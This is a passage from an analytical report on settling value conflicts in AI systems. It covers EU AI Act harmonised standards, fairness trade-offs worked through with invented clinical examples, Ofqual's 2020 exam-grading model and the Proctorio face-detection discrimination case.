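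The Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, and judged it unsuitable for Article 17 because it uses a different concept of risk and has a different overall objective. ISO's management standards define risk as anything uncertain that could affect an organisation's objectives, while the AI Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. An automated marker that undermarks second-language pupils harms them, but it might pose little risk to its maker's objectives if nobody complained.

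JTC 21's own draft standard, prEN 18286, went out for public enquiry in the autumn of 2025. It failed when the enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, falling short on both the number of national members in favour and the population-weighted count, as ETUC reported. The enquiry produced 1,288 comments. The project editor prepared a response to each, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March for people who wanted a response reconsidered.

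The revised text passed its formal vote, which closed on 11 June according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC announced the approval in *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) and adopted the standard on 12 July. The Commission then published the reference in the Official Journal, and EN 18286:2026 has applied as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Providers can therefore already use it to claim the presumption of conformity for the quality management duties it covers, more than a year before those duties apply to AI systems that mark exams.

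EN 18286 is about how a company organises its work, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates considerably when it says the standard "changes everything". Under the October 2025 draft, quality can mean just compliance with the Act's requirements for providers. The draft has chapters on topics including managing data, checking systems, monitoring them after sale and reporting serious incidents. A company could have all these procedures and still sell an exam-marking system that many teachers would consider too inaccurate. The draft also has an annex on consulting people about their fundamental rights, but it is informative, so a company could comply with the standard without following it. The final version may differ, given the number of comments on the draft.

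Other standards in the set, still drafts when ETUC described them in February 2026, come closer to the values themselves. One covers only bias that the provider or deployer did not intend. It could help to detect an exam marker's accidental penalty for unusual phrasing. It would be little use against the admissions rule discussed earlier, which gave extra points to children who speak the national language at home, because the school would have intended that preference. Another draft, on risk management, contains methods for deciding whether a provider's measures achieve "an acceptable level of risk". Like "appropriate" in Article 15, this leaves open who decides what is acceptable.

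### General standards under sector profiles

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard can't set meaningful thresholds. An AI system is usually one part of a larger arrangement of people, machines and procedures, and the tolerable error rate depends on the whole arrangement. The share of harmful posts that a content moderation tool might acceptably miss would be intolerable as the share of diagnoses missed by a medical tool.

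They therefore propose two layers. A general standard would define families of tests and the evidence a provider must keep. Sector profiles, which are shorter standards for particular uses, would refer to those tests and add the conditions for passing them. In their example, a general standard defines tests of how well a system performs on unfamiliar data, and a clinical profile for triage sets a minimum sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of urgent patients the system flags as urgent, and specificity is the share of non-urgent patients it does not flag. The profile would also require the system's confidence estimates to be accurate for specified groups of patients. A rail profile could use the same tests with different thresholds.

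The general layer would also have to handle systems that give different answers to the same input. An exam marker based on a language model might give an essay 14 points on Monday and 16 on Tuesday. Bisconti and Galisai suggest treating a test as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable, even when individual outputs differ. A tester could mark the same 500 essays twenty times and report how much the average error and the number of failing grades vary across runs. Where nobody knows the right threshold yet, Bisconti and Galisai would have providers release a system in stages and monitor it for signs of harm.

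This is a sensible way to organise the work, and it would reduce duplication because laboratories could use the same methods in several sectors. In practice, though, Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge that the medical device authority and the AI authority might each assume the other was checking a particular point. They suggest training the authorities in both layers and having them cooperate.

But the proposal leaves open who should make the final decision on the thresholds. According to Bisconti and Galisai, the tolerance for error comes from the risks of the field, its regulation and "societal expectations". Society has not agreed on an expected sensitivity for triage software, so somebody would have to translate those expectations into a number.

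### Who should set the thresholds?

Critics object that standards bodies make choices that belong to elected legislators. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, proposes banning the use of standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting and that the public can't find out whom the experts work for.

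Its second point is largely correct. CEN and CENELEC's rules keep working documents within the bodies involved, and the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. People outside the process would therefore struggle to trace how those 1,288 comments changed EN 18286, or whose comments were accepted.

The first point is harder to judge. The Commission replied that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of JTC 21. Its evidence was a spring 2025 survey, which 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered. More than half of the respondents could mean as few as 74 people, who would be only 38% of the committee if everyone who did not respond worked in industry. The true share is probably higher, but the survey can't establish a majority. "Independent" might also include consultants with industry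 clients, which is why the complainant wanted consultants to disclose whom they represent.

Headcounts are an imperfect guide to influence, since following a standard for years takes time and money. ANEC, which represents consumers, receives an average of €1.37 million a year from the EU for its work on standards of every kind, from toys to AI. A large technology company can easily spend more. ANEC still has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the convenor of the group that produced EN 18286 comes from an association of small businesses, so "Big Tech" is not the only part of industry represented. The Commission also makes the reasonable point that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies will be the main users of the result.

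The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the complaint in September 2025. After receiving the Commission's reply, she wrote to its president in April 2026 that the remaining questions about transparency were significant because harmonised standards are part of EU law and can affect fundamental rights (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration (summarised in European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards meaningfully before approving them, but suggested ways it could encourage more openness. Her inquiry was about the Commission's supervision, so the decision doesn't settle which choices a standards committee should make.

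Defenders of the system reply that the law sets the aims and standards only specify how to meet them. Legislators decided that high-risk AI must be accurate, and engineers work out how to measure accuracy. If a standard falls short of the law, the European Parliament or a member state can formally object, and the Commission can withdraw its reference to the standard. The Commission can also write "common specifications" if the standards bodies don't produce adequate standards.

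The triage example is a good test of this reply, because no statute fixes a minimum sensitivity for triage software. Suppose 1,000 people come to an emergency department and 100 of them need urgent care. The developer can set the same software in two ways (the figures are invented):

| | Cautious setting | Selective setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Urgent patients missed | 5 | 15 |
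| Non-urgent patients flagged as urgent | 270 | 90 |

The cautious setting finds ten more urgent patients than the selective setting and raises 180 more false alarms, or 18 for each extra patient found. Evidence could settle part of the argument. If having 365 people in the urgent queue delayed treatment so badly that more patients died than under the selective setting, hardly anyone would defend the cautious one. But the cautious setting might instead save some lives while hundreds of people in pain wait several hours longer because non-urgent cases are ahead of them. Engineers can calculate the ratio of 18 to 1, but they aren't trained to judge whether it is worth it.

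The ratio also depends on how many patients need urgent care. If only 20 in 1,000 do, the cautious setting finds two more of them but also raises 196 more false alarms, or 98 for each extra patient found. Bisconti and Galisai are therefore right to tie thresholds to a stated range of prevalence, the share of patients who need urgent care. A single minimum for all of Europe would mean different trade-offs in a city trauma centre and a rural clinic.

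Suppose JTC 21 wrote a standard for this triage software. Under the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and should avoid interpreting legal requirements. It is hard to see how a triage standard could do both. Setting a minimum of 95% would mean interpreting the word "appropriate" in Article 15. Without a minimum, the provider would choose the number, and it might prefer whichever setting drew fewer complaints from hospitals.

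The distinction between aims and means therefore fails for this threshold, although it works for much of a standard's content. How to calculate sensitivity, how many cases to test and how to report uncertainty are mostly technical matters. The safeguards don't fully solve this problem. A formal objection comes only after the standard's reference is published, and the Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text meets the legal requirements. BEUC's proposed ban might not help either, because a sensitivity figure doesn't look like a definition of a right, even though it determines who waits.

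Legislators can't realistically vote on every such number, and many would be out of date within a few years. It would be more workable for the standards committee to decide how to measure performance and for a public health authority to set the minimum for each use. The authority would consult clinicians and patients, and publish its reasons. The hospital could then use its Article 27 assessment to check whether the minimum suits its own patients. The Commission's October 2026 proposal to reform the standards system would speed up the process and increase the representation of smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Neither change would by itself give patients more say in how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one urgent case.

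## What a value conflict is and how it can be settled

It is hard to set a minimum sensitivity for triage software because finding more urgent patients can mean making others wait longer in pain. A choice like this involves a value conflict, which exists when three conditions hold:

1. Someone has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values matter to the choice.
2. Different values favour different options.
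3. No value trumps all the others. A value trumps another if any gain in it, however small, outweighs any loss in the other, however large.

The blood pressure app discussed earlier meets all three conditions. The sealed app keeps every reading on the patient's phone, while the clinic app sends every reading to the patient's clinic. If privacy means secrecy, the sealed app is better for privacy and the clinic app is better for safety. Neither value always outweighs the other, since hardly anyone would let a patient die to keep one reading secret, or publish everyone's medical records to prevent one fainting fit.

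A value conflict is not always a moral dilemma, in which someone has two duties and can fulfil only one. If the company owes its patients reasonable privacy and reasonable safety, a compromise design could provide both without being the best for either.

### Four kinds of disagreement

A designer working alone can face a conflict between values. Van de Poel distinguishes this from a conflict between people, who may disagree about:

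1. whether a value is relevant. A patient's wife uses the same blood pressure cuff. He thinks her privacy matters to the design, but the company doesn't.
2. how important a value is compared with others. A doctor and a patient both care about privacy and safety, but the doctor puts safety first.
3. which conception of a value is best. One patient thinks privacy means secrecy, and another thinks it means control.
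4. how to specify a value. Two patients agree that privacy means control, but one wants the app to ask before every transmission and the other wants to decide once a year.

It helps to identify the kind of disagreement, because evidence is most useful when people disagree about whether a measure serves the value it is meant to protect. For example, if a trial found that patients soon approve every request without reading it, frequent requests would give them little control.

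### Conflicts that a better design removes

Whether two values conflict depends on the available options. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in 1953, the Dutch government planned to close off the Eastern Scheldt estuary with a dam. This would have protected people but destroyed a valuable tidal habitat. In 1972 students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close when a flood threatened. Their design removed much of the conflict between safety and ecology without making either value less important.

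*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, gives an example from AI, where audit logs improve accountability but create privacy risks. A hospital could reduce the conflict by logging which staff member opened a record and when, without copying the record itself. The framework encourages people to look for measures that serve several requirements at once, but doesn't expect them to eliminate every tension.

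*Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) recommends asking what causes a conflict to find out whether it can be removed. Suppose the blood pressure app gives older patients more false alarms than younger ones. If this happens because their cuffs fit badly, better cuffs would make the app both fairer and more accurate. But new cuffs won't close the gap if the cause is that dangerous readings are more common among older patients.

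### A conflict within fairness

Suppose a clinic checks the app's warnings for 100 patients over 70 and 100 patients under 50. Of these, 50 of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones are in danger. In both groups the app warns 80% of the patients in danger, and 80% of its warnings are right.

| Measure | Over 70 | Under 50 | Norm behind wanting equal figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate: share of patients in danger who get a warning | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | People who need help should have the same chance of getting it |
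| Positive predictive value: share of warnings that are right | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | A warning should mean the same thing whoever gets it |
| False positive rate: share of patients not in danger who get a warning | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | People who are well should have the same chance of avoiding a false alarm |
| Share of all patients who get a warning | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | Each group should get warnings in the same proportion |

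The app satisfies the norms in the top two rows and violates the others. The norm in the bottom row is hard to defend here, because older patients need more warnings. But the difference in false positive rates is serious, because a healthy older patient is four times as likely to get a false alarm as a healthy younger one.

The developers can't fix this by adjusting the app while keeping the top two rows as they are. Let p be the share of a group in danger, FNR the share of those patients whom the app misses, and PPV the share of its warnings that are right. In a group of N people, the app gives N × p × (1 − FNR) correct warnings. For each correct warning, it gives (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which at 80% means one false warning for every four correct ones. Dividing the false warnings by the N × (1 − p) people who are well gives the false positive rate:

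FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the older group this is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20%, and for the younger group it is 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5%. Only p, the base rate, differs between the two calculations. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used this formula to explain the COMPAS dispute, where the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

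Equal false positive rates would have serious drawbacks for the clinic. If the clinic lowered the older group's rate to 5% and kept the warnings 80% reliable, the app would find only 10 of the 50 older patients in danger. If the clinic instead raised the younger group's rate to 20% and the app still found 16 of the 20 in danger, the younger patients would also get 16 false warnings, so half of their warnings would be wrong.

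The conflict disappears if the groups have equal base rates or the app makes no mistakes. It also shrinks if the clinic accepts small differences between the groups. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) counted the combinations of error rates and predictive values that satisfy all three standards. When they raised the permitted difference from zero to ten percentage points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314. With a permitted difference of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. The clinic's base rates differ by 30 points, but a more accurate app could still stay within the five-point limit. If 93% of its warnings were right, the false positive rates would be about 6% and 1.5%.

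Bell and colleagues also looked for fair selections in five real datasets. In Ukrainian exam results, they found them for mathematics, where urban and rural base rates differed by 12 points, but not for German, where the difference was 18. However, their program used the actual outcomes to make its selections. The tests therefore show that fair selections often exist, but not that a developer who has to predict the outcomes could find them.

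A gap that looks small as a difference can look large as a ratio. Rates of 6% and 1.5% are only 4.5 points apart, but one is four times the other. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) warns that the choice between the two can determine whether possible discrimination is noticed. The four-fifths rule from American employment law uses a ratio. It treats a selection rate for a protected group that is less than 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of discrimination. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports several measures because a single one can hide the most important trade-off.

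People may also change their behaviour in response to a system, which changes the base rates. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, prove that this can remove the incompatibility. For example, a tax authority could set fines so that two groups cheat equally often. Its fraud detector could then have equal error rates and equally reliable findings for both groups. But the authority might have to fine one group more than the other for the same offence, which many people would also consider unfair.

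Equal false positive rates also may not be a good aim. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's rate depends heavily on who is in the group. If 50 more healthy older people started using the app and none of them got a warning, the older group's rate would fall from 20% to 10%, even though the original patients would get as many false alarms as before.

Adding more fairness measures helps, but it can't prove that a system is fair. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that if two groups' data differ, a system that satisfies every criterion on a finite list still violates some other criterion. Not every violation is an injustice, though. For example, older patients may have higher blood pressure, which violates a criterion of equal average readings even if no one has treated them unfairly. The theorem is a good reason to distrust a certificate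 that calls a system "fair" without naming the criteria.

Penn and Patty note that the statistical measures don't account for whose errors matter or how much harm the errors do. With the app, a missed danger could kill someone, while a false alarm might lead to a phone call and some worry. Giving people in danger an equal chance of a warning therefore seems more important than equalizing false alarm rates. If every alarm led to a risky medical procedure, the answer might be different.

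### Four ways to settle a conflict between values

Van de Poel describes four strategies for conflicts between values: optimising, setting thresholds, respecifying a value and finding a new design. To compare them using invented figures, suppose 1,000 people use the blood pressure app for a year and 100 of them have an emergency. The alert app, which resembles the fourth company's design described earlier, sends only dangerous readings, and only to clinics that patients have approved.

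| Design | Emergencies treated in time | Readings that leave patients' phones |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed app | 60 | 0 |
| Alert app | 85 | 2,500 |
| Clinic app | 95 | 500,000 |

To optimise, the company puts both values on a common scale and chooses the design with the highest total. The alert app gets 25 more emergencies treated in time than the sealed app and shares 2,500 more readings, or 100 readings for each extra emergency. The clinic app gets ten more treated in time than the alert app but shares 497,500 more readings, or almost 50,000 for each extra emergency. A company willing to share up to 1,000 readings for each extra emergency treated in time should therefore choose the alert app.

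The weak point of a common scale is the exchange rate between values. Cost-benefit analysis uses money as the scale, but the amounts people give depend on how they are asked. They typically ask for more money to give up a piece of nature than they would pay to keep it, and the same could happen with privacy. A common scale also lets one patient's gain cancel another's loss, as in the weighted average for the library chatbot.

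Rankings alone cannot give the company a universal method for settling value conflicts without exchange rates. The clinic app ranks first on safety and last on privacy, and the sealed app ranks last on safety and first on privacy. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no general method can combine voters' rankings into a consistent overall ranking while meeting four modest conditions. The method must accept any set of rankings, respect unanimous preferences, compare two options without regard to a third, and not let one voter decide everything. The proof also works if values take the place of voters. The company can still make a reasoned decision in a particular case.

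The company can set a threshold for each value and accept any design that meets them all. If it requires at least 80 emergencies treated in time and at most 10,000 shared readings, only the alert app passes. This method needs no exchange rate between the values, but someone has to justify the thresholds. Several designs might pass, or none. A strict threshold can also exclude an attractive design, such as one with 79 emergencies treated in time and only ten shared readings. Thresholds are most convincing when they come from a law or a clear moral duty.

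Respecifying means looking for another adequate interpretation of one of the values. The alert app fails a privacy requirement that no reading leaves the phone, but it passes a requirement that no reading reaches anyone the patient hasn't approved. Refrigerator makers respecified safety in the 1990s. They had defined it as using a coolant that does not burn, which ruled out some coolants that were better for the climate. They later defined it as a low risk of explosion for the whole refrigerator, and found that they could achieve this with flammable coolants.

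The danger is that a company will weaken a value until the conflict disappears. For example, it could define privacy as compliance with its own terms of service, and every design would pass. The refrigerator makers' change was legitimate because people wanted non-flammable coolants to prevent fires and explosions, and the new requirement still served that purpose.

A new design can change the options. Suppose the phone sounds an alarm and, if the patient doesn't respond within five minutes, calls a neighbour the patient has chosen and alerts the clinic. If this design got 90 emergencies treated in time and shared only 300 readings, it would be better than the alert app on both values. The clinic app would still get five more emergencies treated in time, so some conflict would remain. The new design would also create a new problem, because the neighbour would learn about the patient's illness.

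Muhlenbach (2020), in *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, describes how a music service that promotes independent artists tried this. The service wanted its recommendations to be diverse but still useful to the listener. Its designers measured how far apart pieces of music sound to people, then built a recommender that favours music at a moderate distance from what someone already likes. A fan of trip hop might get dub or acid house, but not classical. Muhlenbach presents this as respecting values that had seemed contradictory. It is probably better described as a good compromise, since someone still has to decide what distance is moderate, and the service adjusts it when listeners complain.

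These strategies work better in combination. The company could first use thresholds to exclude designs that violate patients' rights, then look for new designs, and only then weigh the remaining ones against each other, since trade-offs are easier to defend once every option is acceptable.

### Settling disagreements between people

Value dams and flows is a method from value sensitive design. A value flow is a feature that most stakeholders want, so designers should usually include it. A value dam is a feature that some stakeholders strongly oppose, so designers should avoid it. Suppose 180 of 200 patients want automatic alerts, but 15 strongly object to sending their location with each alert. The designers could include the alerts and leave out the location.

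The method is less helpful when the same feature is both a dam and a flow, for example if those 15 patients object to the alerts themselves. Making alerts optional might solve this, but not every feature can be optional. The method also starts from what people want, so it can support a feature that is popular but discriminatory, like the language rule in the school admissions example.

Stakeholders can also negotiate. The clinic might accept fewer readings in exchange for faster alerts, and patients might accept faster alerts in exchange for a shorter storage period. But van de Poel warns that a compromise may reflect the views of the powerful and neglect marginalised people and future generations. If the clinic pays for the app and can choose another supplier, the company will probably listen to it more than to the patients.

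Deliberation is supposed to depend on reasons rather than bargaining power. In *AI Sustainability in Practice*, Leslie, Rincón and colleagues (2023) list conditions for it, including sincerity, freedom from coercion and an equal opportunity to speak. They recognise that real discussions often fall short, and suggest giving training and technical resources to people who have lacked them. They also recommend separating arguments about consequences from arguments about principles. In their example, an automated planning system would speed up housebuilding but eliminate conversations between council staff and residents. One person might weigh the extra homes against the harm to community life, while another might hold that no number of homes justifies that harm. This separation makes the disagreement clearer but doesn't establish who is right.

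People can agree on requirements without agreeing on the reasons for them. Van de Poel calls this an overlapping consensus, a term he takes from the philosopher John Rawls. For example, two patients and a doctor might accept the same list of requirements for the alert app, one patient because the app shares little data, the other because it asks permission, and the doctor because patients who trust an app record their blood pressure more often.

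Such an agreement may not hold if the product changes. If a university asks for the stored readings for research, the patient who cares about control might accept a consent form, while the one who cares about secrecy might still object. The company should therefore record people's reasons as well as the requirements they agreed on, so that it can tell when a change is likely to reopen the dispute.

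### Are all weightings arbitrary?

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit can measure both. Privacy and safety are plausibly incommensurable. A critic could conclude that any weighting of them is arbitrary, because a ratio of 1,000 readings per emergency would be no better than a ratio of ten or a million.

But people can compare things without a unit. There is no unit of justice, yet a court that hears both sides is clearly more just than one that hears neither. Similarly, an exchange rate of one reading per emergency is clearly too low, because it would mean letting someone die to keep two readings secret. Without a unit, no one can justify an exact weight, but some weights are still more reasonable than others.

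An exact weight is often unnecessary. Of the three original designs, the alert app is the best at any exchange rate between 100 and almost 50,000 readings per emergency, so two people could disagree by a factor of 400 and still choose it. A company that refuses to set a weight still implies one by its choice of design. If it chooses the clinic app over the alert app, it acts as if treating one more emergency in time were worth sharing almost 50,000 readings.

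Some values seem to resist any trade-off. The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that someone who would betray a friend for money doesn't understand friendship. Similarly, a clinic that sold its patients' readings to their employers would betray those patients, even if it spent the money on better care. This is a strong objection to measuring all values on one scale, but it supports setting thresholds rather than concluding that every choice between values is arbitrary.

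The critic has a stronger case when reasonable exchange rates favour different designs. Suppose a hospital finds equally good arguments for 30,000 and 80,000 readings per emergency, so it can't decide between the alert app and the clinic app. The philosopher Ruth Chang describes such options as "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal. If the two apps were equally good, a version of the clinic app that shared one reading fewer would be better than the alert app, but most people who were undecided would stay undecided.

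On Chang's view, reasons can't settle the choice at this point, so the people responsible have to commit themselves to one option. Another hospital could reasonably commit itself to the other. The sealed app is still ruled out, because it gets far fewer emergencies treated in time and remains worse at every rate the hospital considers reasonable. But the hospital would mislead people if it presented its decision as the result of a calculation.

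### What an assessor should record

If someone has settled a conflict by choice, a pass mark alone does not show that choice. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) recommends that a project team publish a Fairness Position Statement explaining in plain language which fairness measures the team chose and why. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* similarly asks people to explain which requirements they consider most important in a particular context and why they find a trade-off acceptable.

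A useful record would also include the rejected options, because readers can't judge a trade-off if they see only one side of it. For the clinic's choice about false alarms, the record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The conflict | Equal detection and equally reliable warnings, against equal false positive rates |
| The chosen option | Keep the present warnings, with false positive rates of 20% for patients over 70 and 5% for those under 50 |
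| The rejected options | Lower the older group's rate to 5% and find 10 of its patients in danger instead of 40. Or raise the younger group's rate to 20%, so that half of its warnings are wrong |
| The reason | A missed danger can kill, while a false alarm usually costs a phone call |
| Who decided, and who objected | The clinic's board, after a meeting with 30 patients. Four patients over 70 objected |
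| Who bears the cost, and what the clinic does for them | Healthy patients over 70. A nurse calls within an hour of each warning |
| What would reopen the decision | A more accurate app, or signs that older patients have begun to ignore warnings |

The assessor can verify the figures and check that the nurse calls within an hour. The board decides whether the reason is good enough, and the assessor's report should identify that decision as a judgement rather than a test result.

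## Value conflicts in education

The clinic's board could record its trade-off because it had measured both sides. Schools and universities have often measured only one side, so the students affected by the other have had to find the problem themselves.

### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act's four high-risk uses in education are admission, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and monitoring tests. In the full wording, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, evaluating learning outcomes includes using the results to "steer the learning process". An AI tutor that grades a pupil's answers and then chooses the next lesson is therefore probably high-risk, unlike one that only explains things. According to the European Commission's *Recital 56* page, the legislators listed these uses because such systems can determine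 the course of someone's education and career, and badly designed ones can repeat old patterns of discrimination.

The Act bans emotion recognition in education, with medical and safety exceptions. Under the definition in the text from Osborne Clarke, an emotion recognition system works from biometric data, such as facial images. A school therefore can't use a camera to find out which pupils look bored, even if the aim is better teaching. A tool that helps a therapist treat a pupil's anxiety might qualify for the medical exception. The ban probably doesn't cover a program that guesses a pupil's mood from the words of an essay, because words are not biometric data, though many pupils would find the program just as intrusive as the camera.

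Teachers also have non-binding guidance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026), which update a first edition from 2022, explain the AI Act, the GDPR and the principles of responsible use to educators. The Council of the EU's *AI in education* (2026) reports that in May 2026 EU member states approved conclusions asking for teachers to remain central to learning.

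In September 2026, the Council of Europe adopted a recommendation on AI literacy, addressed to its 46 member states. The Council's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Literacy for Democratic Societies* (2026), lists 22 principles. One is that claims about the effectiveness and safety of AI must rest on independent scientific evidence that others can scrutinise, and another is that people must be able to contest AI-related decisions and obtain redress.

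### Comparable grades and justice to the individual

When England cancelled its summer exams in 2020 because of COVID-19, the exams regulator, Ofqual, had to arrange grades without them. Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020) describes the government's plan to give students the grades they would most likely have achieved had the exams gone ahead. Schools proposed a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject.

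The proposed grades were generous on the whole. Ofqual wanted a grade from 2020 to mean much the same as one from 2019, which is a matter of fairness to students in other years as well as a convenience for universities. It therefore used a statistical model, which Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calls the direct centre-level performance approach. For each school and subject, the model first calculated what share of students should get each grade:

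P = C + r × (q − p)

C is the share of the school's students who got that grade in recent years. The model then corrected for differences between the 2020 class and earlier ones. Here q is the share predicted for the 2020 class from its earlier exam results, p is the share predicted in the same way for the school's previous classes, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were available.

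Suppose 10% of the history students in a school's previous classes got an A or better (the figures are invented). Earlier exam results predict 14% for the 2020 class and 12% for the previous classes. Because these results are available for every student, the full difference is added, and the 2020 class gets 10% + 1 × (14% − 12%) = 12%, or three such grades among 25 students. The three students whom the teachers ranked highest receive them. If the teachers had proposed six, the students ranked fourth to sixth lose theirs, however good their work was. A later step adjusted the results nationally.

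In classes of about five or fewer, the teachers' grades stood because the school had too little historical data to use. In slightly larger classes, the model gave the teachers' grades some weight. Private schools tend to have smaller classes, so their students benefited more often from this exception.

The model lowered about 39% of the grades that schools had proposed for A levels, the exams that most English 18-year-olds take before university. It lowered about 3.5% by two grades or more. Students received their results on 13 August and protested immediately, and on 17 August the government abandoned the model. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, said it had produced more serious inconsistencies than appeals could resolve. Students then received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. The *Guide to GCSE results for England, 2020* (2020) describes the same rule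 for the exams taken at 16. The share of A-level grades at A or better rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38%, so the government gave up much of the comparability that the model was meant to protect.

Some people had foreseen the problem. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a set of emails released under freedom of information law, includes a complaint that the model would penalise fast-improving schools because it did not account for the trend in their recent results. The model put an outstanding student at a school where nobody had recently got an A at a similar disadvantage.

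A grading model can treat social groups alike on average while making a student's grade depend on what other students at the same school achieved the year before. Comparing social groups would not have exposed this dependence in Ofqual's 2020 model. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the model's adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups. The model lowered better-off students' results more at the top grades and less at lower grades.

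A suitable requirement would be that a student's grade depends only on evidence about that student. Ofqual could have tested this by moving a student on paper to a school with a better record, keeping their earlier results and place in the class ranking the same, and checking whether the grade changed, a test the model would have failed. Ofqual did measure how often the model gave individuals the right grade, using data from 2019, when real results existed. But teachers had not ranked the students in 2019, so Ofqual used the order of their actual exam marks. This measurement therefore assumed a perfect ranking, although in 2020 the accuracy of each student's grade depended on the teachers getting the ranking right.

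Even a very accurate model would have left one injustice that neither test could detect. A student who has done badly all year can still revise hard and do better than expected in an exam, but a student graded by prediction has no such chance. Ofqual might have reduced the conflict by using the model only to flag unlikely sets of grades, then asking the schools concerned for samples of students' work, but it would have needed a great many examiners within a few weeks.

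The AI Act would not have helped, partly because the UK had left the EU. The Act also defines an AI system as one that infers how to generate its outputs, so a formula that statisticians wrote out in full may not qualify, regardless of how much harm it does.

### Exam integrity, privacy and equal treatment

The Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam used a program called Proctorio to prevent cheating in online exams during the pandemic. Honest students benefit from this, since a degree is worth less if others can cheat their way to it. But they lose privacy. According to Ad Valvas, the university's independent newspaper, Proctorio could use students' cameras and microphones, see which websites they visited and check which files they downloaded during an exam. A security flaw, since repaired, would have let criminals use this access to record students through their webcams and get into their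 email. In June 2021 an appeal court nevertheless allowed another institution, the University of Amsterdam, to use proctoring.

Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student at the VU, complained instead that the program had trouble detecting her face. Before an exam, it used the webcam to check whether a face was present. She got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", and the program sometimes shut her out mid-exam, so she had to log in again. According to NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023), she said that it recognised her only after she shone an extra light on her face.

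She took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose rulings are not binding. In December 2022 the Institute made an interim finding that she had shown enough for a presumption of discrimination, the first time anyone had done so for an algorithm. The Institute's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) sets out the evidence. Both sides agreed that the software had sometimes caused her trouble, and academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin. She couldn't inspect the program herself, and the EU's Court of Justice allows people in that position to rely on general data. The VU cited research that an outside party had done for the supplier, but it was not public. The VU's log data did not properly compare her with other students. The Institute gave the VU ten weeks to prove that the software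 had not discriminated.

The Institute's final ruling, in October 2023, reached the opposite conclusion and found that the software had not discriminated against Pocornie. The VU had shown that she had no more login problems than other students, and the Institute attributed the ones she had to an unstable internet connection or her glasses. It limited this conclusion to her case and said that such software might well discriminate in another situation. Given the pressure of the pandemic, it did not fault the university for failing to test the program in advance. However, it did find racial discrimination in how the VU had handled her complaint, which waited seven months, as Ad Valvas' *VU didn't discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint* reports. In its own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), the university apologised but described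 its handling of the complaint only as a lack of care.

Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) objected that the statistical evidence came from one of the VU's own professors and that the Institute had looked at one student in isolation. Bits of Freedom, a digital-rights group, was not neutral, because it had analysed that evidence at the request of the organisation helping Pocornie. Its second objection is a good one, though, because one student's logs are weak evidence of whether a program is biased. Suppose the webcam check fails 9% of the time for dark-skinned students and 3% of the time for everyone else. A dark-skinned student who logs in ten times has a 0.91¹⁰ = 39% chance of no failures, so a program could be badly biased even if a particular student had no unusual trouble with it. The Institute had to decide whether the VU had discriminated against Pocornie,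 but a university deciding whether to use the program needs to know the failure rates for both groups.

Equal treatment could require that the check recognises students of every skin colour equally often at the first attempt, in the kinds of room where they take exams. A tester would recruit volunteers with a range of skin tones, sit them in daylight and under a weak desk lamp, with and without glasses, and count the failed first attempts. Using volunteers also makes the test easier to do lawfully, since the GDPR generally bans using data about people's ethnicity but allows it with explicit consent.

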